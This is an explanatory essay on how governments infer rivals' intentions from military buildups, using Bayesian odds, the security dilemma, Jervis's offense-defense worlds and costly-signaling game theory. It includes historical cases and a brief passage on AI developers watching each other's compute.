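# Inferring a Rival's Intentions from Military Buildups, the Security Dilemma, and AI Competition

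## Capability, intention and the ambiguity of massed forces

Governments infer a rival's intentions partly by watching its armed forces. They cannot see the plan behind a deployment, and the same troops can serve several plans. In May 1968 the Soviet Union mobilized army units and moved them to the border of Czechoslovakia, whose reforms alarmed Moscow. According to Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), the units reached the border on 7 and 8 May, and commanders reportedly issued one regiment its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, then withdrew the ammunition. The troops waited in readiness for more than three months before invading on 20–21 August.

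Someone watching in mid-May could have explained those troops in at least five ways. Moscow might have decided to invade, or it might have hoped to coerce the Czechoslovak leaders into changing course, which calls for much the same divisions in much the same places. It might have wanted to deter Western governments from getting involved, or to defend against trouble it feared from across the border. Or the troops might have been on an exercise, the official reason for sending more of them into Czechoslovakia itself that June. These purposes also overlap, since an exercise can carry a threat or hide an attack. Russia made its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine look like training, according to a Hoover Institution study of strategic surprise (2026). Anyone could see those preparations in commercial satellite pictures and social media posts, as War on the Rocks pointed out in May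 2022, but more pictures of the tanks would not have settled their purpose.

### Capability, intention and motive

A capability is what an actor can do with its forces or systems. An intention is what the actor plans to do, and under what conditions. A motive is the reason for the plan. Yarhi-Milo distinguishes intentions from motives in this way in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence agencies judge adversaries. The distinction matters because an observer who has correctly identified a state's motive can still be wrong about its plan. Rosato points out in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that a state seeking only security may plan to get it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals.

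The plan may also be conditional, as when a government sends its army to the border intending to attack unless the neighbor gives way. If the neighbor gives way, no attack follows, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the government never intended one. Grabo makes this point about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States did not bomb the Soviet missile sites because Moscow agreed to remove them. In such a plan, coercion and attack are parts of the same intention, and the target's response helps determine whether the attack happens.

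Sometimes there is no decision to discover. A government may send troops forward to keep an option open and put off the choice. Yarhi-Milo describes "opportunistic" states, which would like a change in their favor and may hold contingent plans for one, but will not act while the cost looks high. And decisions do not last. New leaders take office, the old ones think again, an alliance shifts or a new weapon arrives. Rosato regards this as the deepest part of the problem, since even perfect knowledge of today's plan would not cover next year's. He concludes that great powers cannot be confident of one another's peaceful intentions, a conclusion to which Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

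A buildup may be evidence about one intention but tell us little about another, so it helps to specify which intention is in question. Defence24's *Russia stockpiles new tanks near NATO* (2026) describes satellite images of a Russian storage base about 500 kilometers from NATO territory. The base is filling with equipment, reportedly including new T-90M tanks, while Russia is still fighting in Ukraine. The article interprets the stockpiling as a long-term rebuilding of strength and reports no sign of an imminent operation. A reader could accept that assessment for the coming winter and still be quite unsure what Russia will intend in 2030.

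An old military precept tells intelligence officers to estimate what the enemy can do, not what he intends to do. This is sound advice for a field commander, who has to be ready for what the opposing force could do and can be destroyed by a wrong guess about its plans. Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for three decades, held that national leaders must also first understand a rival's capabilities. But she thought that intelligence written for them could not stop there, because they expect to be told what is going to happen. She also doubted that capabilities are easier to estimate than intentions. Analysts usually underestimate a buildup while it is going on. Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the Korean offensive of November 1950 were probably at least double most estimates of the time. Analysts also often estimate ammunition and fuel by assuming that supplies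 travel with the units. During the Vietnam War, Hanoi plainly intended to supply its forces in the south, but it was very hard to tell how much was getting through.

Grabo went further and called an extraordinary buildup "often the single most important and valid indication of intent." She argued that states do not ordinarily pay for great concentrations of combat power without expecting to use them. She asked skeptics to imagine the German High Command in the spring of 1944, looking across the Channel at the Allied armies in England and wondering whether anyone could judge their purpose. Schaub (2009) is much less hopeful in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* He grants that a capability suggests a general direction, but says it does not show the conditions under which its owner would use it.

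The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Grabo called the 1944 case extreme, and the two sides were already at war, so the Germans hardly needed the buildup to know that an attack was likely. In peacetime, how strongly a buildup indicates an attack depends on how often armies mass without attacking.

### What a buildup does to the odds

The rule for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives is Bayes' rule. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explained it to fellow intelligence officers after taking part in tests of the method at the CIA. He used the form that works with odds:

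revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of war before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst judges a troop deployment to a border twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The ratio is 2, so the odds of war double, whatever they were before.

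How much a buildup should worry an observer depends heavily on how often crises end in attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of crises between hostile neighbors end in an attack, and that a buildup appears before 95% of the attacks and in 30% of the crises that end without an attack. The prior odds of an attack are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.30, a little over 3. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 6, so seeing a buildup raises the chance of an attack from 5% to about 14%.

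The observer needs the chance of an attack given a buildup, but the 95% figure is the chance of a buildup given an attack. Most people would guess too high because they remember that figure. Readers of histories of surprise attack can easily make the same mistake, because these histories cover only the cases that ended in an attack. They describe troops massing before nearly every one, but omit the armies that massed and then went home.

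A second indicator (a step one would expect an actor to take before a given action) might be the opening of field hospitals near the border. If the army opens them before 80% of attacks and in only 5% of other crises, the likelihood ratio is 16. If the hospitals are independent of the buildup, they raise the odds of attack from 1:6 to 16:6, or a chance of about 73%.

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. The field hospitals are diagnostic because they rarely appear when no attack is coming. The buildup precedes more of the attacks but is only weakly diagnostic, because it also appears in many crises that end without one. The absence of a buildup is very informative here. Only 5% of attacks come without a buildup, compared with 70% of the other crises, so an observer who sees no buildup can lower their estimate of the chance of attack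 from 5% to less than 0.5%.

The same arithmetic is easier to follow as a count of 4,000 imaginary crises:

| What the observer has seen | Crises that end in attack | Crises that do not | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |
| A buildup | 190 | 1,140 | 14% |
| A buildup and field hospitals, independent | 152 | 57 | 73% |
| A buildup and field hospitals, when hospitals appear only with buildups | 160 | 190 | 46% |

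The last row shows what goes wrong when the indicators are not independent. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if field hospitals are equally common with and without a buildup, both among crises that end in attack and among those that do not. That is doubtful, because any large camp of soldiers needs doctors, even one set up for an exercise or a bluff. Suppose hospitals appear only alongside a buildup, but still appear in 80% of crises that end in attack and 5% of those that do not. Once the observer has seen the buildup, the hospitals' likelihood ratio is about 5 instead of 16, and seeing them raises the chance of attack to 46%. In the limiting case, the second report only repeats the first through another channel, so its ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 14%.

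Zlotnick found a subtler version of this in the hypothesis of "no attack", which combines very different situations. He imagined a great power that threatens a small neighbor and finally invades it. By the time troops move to the border, the warnings, propaganda and alerts have already ruled out the possibility that little is happening. The remaining possibilities are invasion and extreme pressure short of invasion, and the troop movement is almost as likely under either.

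The invented numbers can illustrate this too. Suppose 950 of the 3,800 crises without an attack are campaigns of heavy pressure, with buildups in 90% of them, and the rest are calmer, with buildups in 10%. The overall rate of buildups in crises without an attack is still 30%. Suppose also that threats come before every attack and in every pressure campaign, but in none of the calmer crises. An observer who has heard the threats should already put the chance of attack at 17%, and the buildup raises it only to 18%. Zlotnick remarked that experienced analysts know well that evidence near the climax of a crisis is ambiguous when it arrives and looks telling only afterwards.

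Prior beliefs matter just as much. A buildup that raises one observer's estimate of the chance of attack from 5% to 14% would raise another's from 50% to 76%, and both would have reasoned correctly from the same photographs. In practice, the prior also affects how observers judge the evidence, which the rule does not allow for. Zlotnick gives the example of an analyst who doubts refugees' reports of missiles in Cuba because he already finds it hard to believe that Moscow would do anything so foolish.

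Bayes' rule also doesn't protect analysts against a rival changing its plan. A report from January is evidence about the rival's policy in January, and is already somewhat less useful for judging its policy in February. Zlotnick also found it difficult to handle evidence that influences the rival's plan instead of reflecting it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying the rule mechanically might reason that such warnings are more likely if missiles are on the way, and so raise the estimated odds of a deployment. But Kennedy presumably hoped his warnings would make a deployment less likely. Zlotnick advised analysts to judge directly how such evidence would affect the outcome.

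### Two ways to be wrong

An observer who puts the chance of attack at 14%, or at 73%, still has to decide whether to act. The observer could miss a coming attack or fear one that nobody planned. Over the 4,000 crises in the table, a government that raises the alarm at every buildup will miss only 10 of the 200 attacks but raise 1,140 false alarms. If it waits until it also sees field hospitals, and these are independent of the buildup, false alarms drop to 57 and missed attacks rise to 48.

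McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, explains why reducing missed attacks tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. Evidence comes in degrees, but an alarm is either on or off, so somebody has to choose how strong the evidence must be to trigger it. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. Only better evidence, or better use of it, can reduce both errors. When the event is rare, even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms. McClelland gives the example of a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 2% of a company's employees use drugs, only 28% of those who test positive are users.

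The threshold for mobilizing depends on how bad each error would be. If being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as mobilizing for nothing, mobilizing makes sense once the chance of attack passes 10%, and the buildup alone is enough to justify it. If the two errors are equally bad, the chance has to pass 50%. But a false alarm can do far more harm than a wasted mobilization. Schaub warns that threatening a rival who had no plan to act may provoke him, and he counts Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, to guard against an American invasion that Khrushchev believed was coming, as a damaging error of this type. The rival may read the precautions as preparations for attack and respond in kind, starting a spiral of mutual fear.

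A recent error can also shift the threshold for raising an alarm. McClelland suggests that American intelligence became readier to raise the alarm after missing the attacks of September 2001, and soon afterwards wrongly reported weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. This is a conjecture based on two events, but experiments do show that people adjust their thresholds when the consequences of a miss or a false alarm change.

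AI developers and their governments now face a similar problem when they watch one another. An outsider can photograph a rival's data center and estimate its compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. An outsider may also notice a capability jump, a sudden large gain in what a developer's systems can do. It is an open question whether any of this reveals what the developer or its government intends to do with the systems. The question is harder than it is for massed forces in at least one respect, because there is hardly any record of past AI buildups with known outcomes from which to estimate a likelihood ratio.

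## The security dilemma and how it is misread

In 1950 the German-born political scientist John Herz named the problem behind spirals of mutual fear the "security dilemma." He started from anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements. Charles Glaser, one of the main theorists of the problem, quotes him in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) as saying that states acquire more and more power "to escape the impact of the power of others." Other states then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first state a reason to acquire still more.

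The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament at about the same time, with more attention to psychology. A government knows that it means no harm and easily forgets that its rival cannot know this. Butterfield blamed human fear and sinfulness more than anarchy. He also thought the predicament was the underlying cause of every war, which is hard to reconcile with the Second World War, because Hitler wanted conquest and reassurance would not have satisfied him.

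Most later work builds on Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He defines the dilemma as the problem that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain, however, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

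### Restraint as a stag hunt

Jervis explained the problem with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. For states, staying at one's post means holding back from arming. Jervis ranked the four outcomes without giving them values, so these numbers for what a state gains are only an illustration:

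| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60% will therefore arm, even though it would prefer that neither side arm. If its rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had held back.

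Suppose that holding back alone is a disaster, worth −2 instead of 0. Holding back is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, and *p* has to exceed 4/5 for it to be the better choice. The state has more to lose by trusting the rival, even though the rival is no more hostile than before. Two advisers could agree that there is a 75% chance of restraint and still disagree about arming, because one thinks the country could survive being wrong. Americans had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first.

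A one-point change to any of the four payoffs in the table can lower the required belief from 2/3 to 1/2: raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 or for restraint alone to 1, or lowering the payoff for arming alone to 2 or for mutual arming to 1. This is why some American analysts around 1960 argued that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union would need less trust to hold back. As Jervis noted, however, the United States would lose some of its ability to coerce Moscow, and Moscow might feel freer to act against American interests.

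Governments do not always consider the best outcome, in which both sides hold back. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. It recommended that Britain build, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

The numbers so far are those of a security seeker, a state that wants only to keep what it has. A greedy state would expand even if it felt safe, for the sake of national ambition, ideology, status or its leader's plans. It might value arming alone at 5, above the 4 it gets from mutual restraint, and so would arm regardless of what it expects its rival to do. But a security seeker may attack too. In 1799, by Jervis's account, the French government wanted only to protect the Republic and its satellites, and decided it had to take the offensive to do so.

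In this game, fear can also make a buildup useless as evidence of motive. Suppose a security seeker is sure that any other security seeker would hold back. It will hold back too if the chance that its rival is greedy is below 1/3, or below 1/5 if holding back while the rival arms would be a disaster. Above that threshold, it arms. If security seekers on both sides are this afraid, they arm just as greedy states do, so the likelihood ratio of a buildup as evidence of greed is 1, and an observer learns nothing about the rival's motive from seeing one.

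Cooperation is harder in real rivalries than in the plain stag hunt. Jervis listed the security dilemma among the features the hunt lacks, since a state's weapons endanger its neighbors, while a hunter's rabbit does not endanger the other hunters.

### Jervis's four worlds

According to Jervis, the threat one state's arms pose to another depends on two conditions. The first is the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with defending them. The second is distinguishability, which is how well an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

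The offense-defense balance affects arms races and crises differently. In an arms race, the important factor is the cost of offsetting a rival's new forces. Suppose that 50 cents spent on defense offsets each dollar of forces that could attack. If a rival adds $100 million, the state can restore its safety with $50 million. If that spending alarms the rival, the rival needs only $25 million more, and the race dies out. If offsetting a dollar instead takes two dollars, the same $100 million leads to $200 million, then $400 million, and the race accelerates. In a crisis, the important question is whether existing forces do better by striking first or by waiting. If striking first is better, even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack before its rival does.

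Combining the two conditions gives four worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike | Nuclear missiles that each side could destroy on the ground | Fortifications backed by mobile armies |
| Forces can be told apart | Missile submarines that an enemy can find and sink | Missile submarines that no enemy can find |

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual sense of which weapons are offensive and which are defensive. Nobody can block a full nuclear attack, but an attacker who expects to be destroyed in return has no reason to launch one, so secure retaliation works like a strong defense. Missiles that can only retaliate against cities therefore count as defensive, while a system that shields a state's own cities counts as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation could attack.

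The security dilemma is most dangerous when offense has the advantage and offensive forces look the same as defensive ones. Two nuclear powers with vulnerable missiles would both be tempted to fire first, and each would need the same missiles for retaliation as for a first strike. States seeking security buy the same weapons as aggressors, so an observer can infer very little about a state's intentions from what it buys. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were. The closest historical parallel he found was Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it.

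In his view, most of history fits the world where offensive and defensive forces look alike but defense has the advantage. Armies that man fortifications can also attack, so the type of weapon reveals little about a state's intentions, but the quantity can reveal more. A state that settles for fewer arms than its likely enemy shows that it cannot or does not want to overturn the status quo for the time being. When a state buys more arms than it seems to need, the evidence of its intentions is weaker, because it may be greedy or may be more frightened than its neighbors realize.

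Jervis offered only a hypothetical case of a world where offense has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. In it, two powers rely on missile submarines, and each knows how to hunt the other's. A state that wants only security could show restraint by not building anti-submarine forces. But a government that knows it would never attack may not see why its anti-submarine program should worry anyone.

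If nobody can find the submarines, each side can add to its fleet without endangering the other's, and an aggressor would have to reveal itself by investing in something else. In the Pacific, the naval agreements of 1922 came close to this safest world without nuclear weapons. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands west of Hawaii. This left both countries better able to defend their home waters than to attack across the ocean.

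Scholars dispute whether anyone can make the distinction in practice. Sebastian Rosato cites the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 in his Belfer Center brief as proof that states cannot. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the interwar negotiations, joked that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end you are looking at. Yet Jervis reports that most delegations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Both accounts can be true, since the delegates found no general way to separate offensive from defensive weapons, but most of them agreed on some clear cases.

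The harder problem is that defensive weapons can help a state attack when combined with other weapons. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could only shoot at planes that came within range, but they made its 1973 attack on Israel possible. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected new fortifications facing France to give Germany more freedom to act in Central Europe. A defensive weapon is therefore poor evidence that a state's plans are peaceful. A force made up almost entirely of defensive weapons is much better evidence, but Rosato objects that great powers have too many missions to build one.

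### The same buildup, opposite responses

In a 1976 book, Jervis set out two models of how rivalries lead to war. In the spiral model, a rival arms because it is afraid. Threats and counter-deployments make it more afraid, so it arms further, and each side's defensive response confirms the other's fear. The remedy is to reassure the rival that one's aims are compatible with its own. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness. The remedy is firmness, because concessions lead the rival to doubt its opponent's resolve (the willingness to fight rather than concede) and to demand more.

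If a rival moves ten more divisions to the border, the state's best response under the spiral model is to avoid matching them with forces that could attack, and perhaps to offer mutual limits. Under the deterrence model, it should reinforce quickly and make its commitments clear. Choosing the wrong model is worse than doing nothing, because a firm response alarms a rival that acted out of fear, while conciliation encourages a greedy one.

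Events may not correct the mistake, because the rival's next move fits what the government already believes. A government that takes a frightened rival for a greedy one will reinforce, the rival will send still more divisions, and the government will feel vindicated. A government that makes the opposite mistake will offer concessions, and can conclude that some grievance remains when the rival asks for more.

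Glaser's later work made the choice less stark. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), he argued that the political effects of a military policy depend on both the adversary's motives for expansion and whether the defender's strategy is offensive or defensive. A state can sometimes be firm without being threatening, for instance by strengthening defenses that have little use in an attack. This works best when defense has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. In the most dangerous of Jervis's worlds, the same forces that deter a greedy rival also frighten one that seeks security.

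A state can also be both greedy and insecure. Glaser argued in Foreign Affairs that Russia may be such a mixed state, having invaded Ukraine partly because it thought Ukraine should belong to Russia and partly because NATO's expansion threatened it. If so, restraint alone might have tempted Moscow, while a stronger deterrent would have made it more insecure. He thought NATO may have combined the disadvantages of both policies by holding out the prospect of Ukrainian membership without granting it. This reading depends on contested judgments about Russian motives, as Glaser acknowledges.

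### Misreadings in both directions

The more familiar mistake is to take a security seeker for a greedy state. Governments often make it because they believe their own good intentions are obvious. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. He added that any country that claimed otherwise should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Jervis pointed out that a government that assumes its rival knows it is harmless will treat any objection from the rival as evidence of guilt.

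The same thing can happen when a rival's forces look excessive. Under President Obama, the United States shifted forces toward East Asia because China's military was growing. According to Glaser in Foreign Affairs, China thought the American forces already there were enough for their stated purposes, so it saw the shift as hostile.

But arms beyond what defense requires are sometimes a warning. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any longer, and asked why Germany wanted more arms. Japan's spokesman had used similar logic at the London naval conference of 1930. The United States insisted on limiting Japan to 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers, while Japan wanted 70%, and the spokesman said the American position looked like an attempt to keep open the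 possibility of attack. This kind of inference depends on how well the observer estimates what the other side needs, and Jervis thought that states usually underestimate how threatening they are to others. That bias leads them to underestimate what a rival needs for defense and to mistake ordinary insurance for preparation for conquest.

The opposite mistake is to take a greedy state for a frightened one. Many in Britain believed that the First World War had been avoidable and that mishandled fears had helped cause it, so they were ready to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis observed that British policy would have suited a Germany that accepted the status quo. Knowing about the security dilemma made this error more likely, so teaching statesmen about it will not prevent every misreading.

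A related mistake is to use the term for any rivalry in which both sides arm. Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that if one state is arming to expand, its neighbors face an aggressor and their response is ordinary self-defense. Shiping Tang, in a 2009 conceptual study, likewise limits the term to cases in which neither side has malign intentions. On Tang's definition, a greedy state and its target can still drive each other's arms upward, but their spiral is not a security dilemma. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in a 2008 book, place the dilemma earlier, when a government is still unsure and has to interpret the other side's forces and then decide how to respond. They use "security paradox" for cases in which the response leaves both sides less secure, and "strategic challenge" for cases in which the government has concluded that the other side is hostile.

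Under Schweller's and Tang's usage, whether a rivalry is a security dilemma depends on both sides' motives, which are what the observer is trying to find out. An observer who applies the label because both sides are arming has therefore assumed the answer. Booth and Wheeler's usage avoids this problem but covers many cases in which the rival turns out to be greedy. Some rivalries fit neither description well. Glaser argues in Foreign Affairs that the dispute over Taiwan is not strictly a security dilemma, because China and the United States disagree about the political status quo and about using force to change it. Even weapons that could only defend the island would threaten China's aims by making Taiwan harder to coerce. He still thinks that security-dilemma dynamics make the competition worse.

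### Can states learn each other's motives?

Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that great powers cannot learn enough about each other's intentions to matter, because neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals them. He reasons that even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they have good reason to keep them secret. Indirect signs are also suspect, because an aggressor may act peacefully to lull its victims and a peaceful state may act aggressively to deter attack. In his Belfer Center brief, he adds that great powers rarely disarm enough to prove anything, and that institutions such as the League of Nations demanded too little of members to show which were peaceful. His example against relying on shared ideology is weaker, because he counts Germany in the First World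 War as a liberal power fighting four others, a description that many historians would reject.

In *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), Glaser agreed that states are uncertain about each other's motives and called this uncertainty an essential part of the security dilemma. But he argued that the degree of uncertainty changes as states learn about each other. His evidence was the response to American power after the Cold War. Western Europe and Japan did not form a coalition against the United States, even though it had a larger lead in power than any other state in modern history. Glaser disagreed that the United States was too strong to oppose, because a more unified Europe had the resources to do so and would have had a strong incentive to use them if it had thought Washington wanted to control it. China, which trusted American aims less, was building up its forces.

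This comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of trust. The Europeans and Japanese were longstanding American allies who benefited from American protection, while China was in dispute with Washington over Taiwan. These countries might have behaved in much the same way even if they had understood little about American motives.

Rosato then tested his view on the cases that looked best for the optimists. His book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) covers Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States around 1900, two interwar pairs, and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. According to Irfan (2023), who reviewed the book, Rosato found that the governments remained acutely uncertain about one another throughout. Britain stopped competing with the United States because it lacked resources, and trust played little part. Irfan doubts that the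 late Soviet Union, which could no longer afford to compete, still counts as a great power in the sense the theory requires. A larger problem is that a government can learn a good deal about a rival's intentions and still be uncertain. Leaders who moved from thinking war likely to thinking it unlikely would still express worry in their papers.

Rosato asks whether great powers can be *confident* of each other's peaceful intentions, and by that standard he is probably right that they seldom can. But a state does not need certainty to hold back, because arming has drawbacks too. In the stag hunt, it needed only a belief above 2/3. That threshold rises toward certainty as misplaced trust becomes more damaging. If holding back while the rival arms is worth −20, with the other payoffs unchanged, the required belief is about 96%, and at −100 it is about 99%. Rosato's standard is therefore close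 to the right one for a state that could not survive a single mistake.

Some states can safely wait longer than others for evidence of a rival's intentions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself and then respond. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by the time the evidence was clear. Governments can also lower the stakes by exchanging small concessions one at a time, so that a betrayal does little harm and reveals a lot. Game theorists have worked out which concessions a greedy state would lose too much by imitating.

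Rosato's point that intentions can change is harder to answer. Jervis conceded it too, noting that even perfect inspection cannot rule out new aims later. But inspection can give a state time to respond. If a rival would need five years to build the forces for an attack, and the state would notice within one year and could prepare a defense in two, it only has to keep watching rather than predict the rival's intentions a decade ahead. This reply depends on early warning and affordable defense, and it fails when a sudden attack could decide the war.

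Rosato also denies that the offense-defense balance can relieve the security dilemma. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. He bases this on the logic of the two theories and on the record from 1871 to 1990. Leaders' misjudgments support his view, since a real defensive advantage is little help to governments that believe in the offensive, as many did before 1914. But a condition that never changes cannot by itself explain why great powers compete fiercely at some times and mildly at others. Even if they always compete, a government still has to decide what to build and how much, and it can choose better if it has some idea of its rival's motives.

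Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, argued that restraint is risky for the first state to adopt it. He accepted for the sake of argument Glaser's view that great powers have often behaved recklessly. That state would then be living among reckless rivals, and could not rely on deterring them or on allies arriving in time. Mearsheimer concluded that it might do better to seek a commanding lead in power and should seriously consider preventive war against a rising rival. In stag hunt terms, he was claiming that *p* is too low for restraint. That may well be true of some rivals, but a general record of recklessness does not determine *p* for a particular one. Mearsheimer also admitted that a state that took the offensive to protect itself would probably make its reckless rivals feel more threatened and act more aggressively.

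## Game theory on when a military move reveals intent

A government that wants a concession has reason to look willing to fight even when it is not, and a government that plans to expand has reason to look peaceful. Game theorists therefore ask which other types of actor would have made the same move. An actor's "type" is something it knows about itself but its rival does not, such as how much it values a disputed province. An action is a "costly signal" if it conveys information because an actor of a different type would lose too much by imitating it.

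### Pooling and separating

Suppose a state demands a province from its neighbor. The state may be resolved and value the province at 100, or it may be a bluffer that values it at 30 and would not fight for it. The neighbor cannot tell which. Assume for now that mobilizing the army is certain to win the province.

If mobilizing costs 20, a resolved state gains 80 and a bluffer gains 10, so both mobilize. In this pooling outcome, mobilization has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the neighbor learns nothing from it. If mobilizing costs 50, a resolved state gains 50, but a bluffer would lose 20 and so does not mobilize. In this separating outcome, a neighbor that sees mobilization can be sure it faces a resolved state.

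A bluffer would spend at most 30 on mobilizing, because that is what the province is worth to it. A resolved state that can choose the size of its mobilization therefore has to spend only slightly more than 30 to show its resolve. This makes the cost of a deployment a poor guide to what it reveals, unless the observer also knows how much a bluffer would have been willing to spend.

Mobilizing does not always make the neighbor concede, contrary to the earlier assumption. A neighbor that learns nothing from the mobilization will give up the province only if it already thought the other side was probably resolved. Suppose it concedes when it puts the chance of resolve at one half or more, but initially puts it at one quarter. If every bluffer mobilized, the neighbor's estimate would stay at one quarter, it would resist, and each bluffer would have wasted the 20 it spent. If no bluffer mobilized,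 the neighbor would always concede to a mobilization, so a bluffer would gain by mobilizing.

The equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behavior, lies between these extremes. Out of 12 such states, 3 are resolved and 9 are bluffers. All 3 resolved states mobilize, but only 3 of the bluffers do, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A neighbor that sees a mobilization therefore puts the chance of resolve at one half. It concedes two-thirds of the time, so a bluffer wins 20 on average, the same amount it spends on mobilizing, and has no reason to bluff more or less often. This partly informative outcome is probably more common than either extreme.

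### Sunk costs and tied hands

The 20 and the 50 are sunk costs, which a state bears whether or not it fights. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) contrasts them with tied hands, where a leader makes it more damaging to back down later but loses nothing if nobody challenges the threat. The idea of tying hands came from the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, Schelling and others saw hand-tying in binding alliance treaties, brinkmanship and even giving computers the power to start a war. Fearon's main example was the audience cost, the political punishment a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down.

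Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war over the province, and fighting subtracts 35 from each side's payoff. War is worth 15 to the resolved state (half of 100, minus 35) and −20 to the bluffer, while backing down is worth 0. If a leader makes a public vow with a penalty of 5 for breaking it, a bluffer whose threat fails will still back down. If the penalty is 30, backing down is worse than war, so the bluffer will fight. The resolved state would fight anyway, so it loses nothing by making the strongest vow available, whereas a bluffer that made the same vow would commit itself to a war it does not want.

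In Fearon's model, leaders don't bluff with either method. Tying hands gives them a better result on average than sinking costs, but it carries a higher risk of war. Tying hands can also change a leader's intention, so an observer who correctly judged the leader to be a bluffer before a speech could be wrong afterward.

Audience costs are probably not often that large. Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

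### Mobilization does both

Troops are expensive, but they also help to win wars. Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilization therefore sinks costs and ties hands at once. Suppose a state values the province at 60 and has an even chance of winning. War is worth −5 to it, so it would back down. If it mobilizes, it can't recover the money it spends, whether or not it fights. But if mobilizing raises its chance of winning to 70%, war is worth 7, and the state would now rather fight than back down.

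Earlier theorists had played down mobilization as a signal because its financial cost is seldom a leader's main concern in a crisis. Slantchev replied that this argument overlooks how mobilization affects the fighting. In his model, a defender holds a territory and decides how much to spend on protecting it. A challenger then decides whether to mobilize and how heavily, but the defender does not know how much the challenger values the territory. The defender can give way, attack first or resist. If it resists, the challenger must attack or back down. Each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the forces mobilized.

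In one of his numerical examples, multiplied here by 100, the territory is worth 60 to the defender and anything from 0 to 100 to the challenger, with every value equally likely. Fighting costs the defender 20 and the challenger only 1. The defender's best choice is to spend 25. His formulas then give these results:

| Value of the territory to the challenger | Challenger's mobilization | Outcome |
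|---|---|---|
| Below 36 | None | The defender keeps the territory |
| 36 to 55 | About 5 to 12 | War |
| Above 55 | 50 | The defender gives way |

If the challenger mobilizes 12 against the defender's 25, the defender would win about two times in three, so it resists. If the challenger mobilizes 50, the defender's chance falls to about one in three. The defender values the territory at 60, so its expected gain from fighting is about 20, which only matches its losses from war, and it gives way. A challenger that values the territory at 45 will not put 50 into mobilizing to get it peacefully, and prefers to fight with a smaller force and risk losing.

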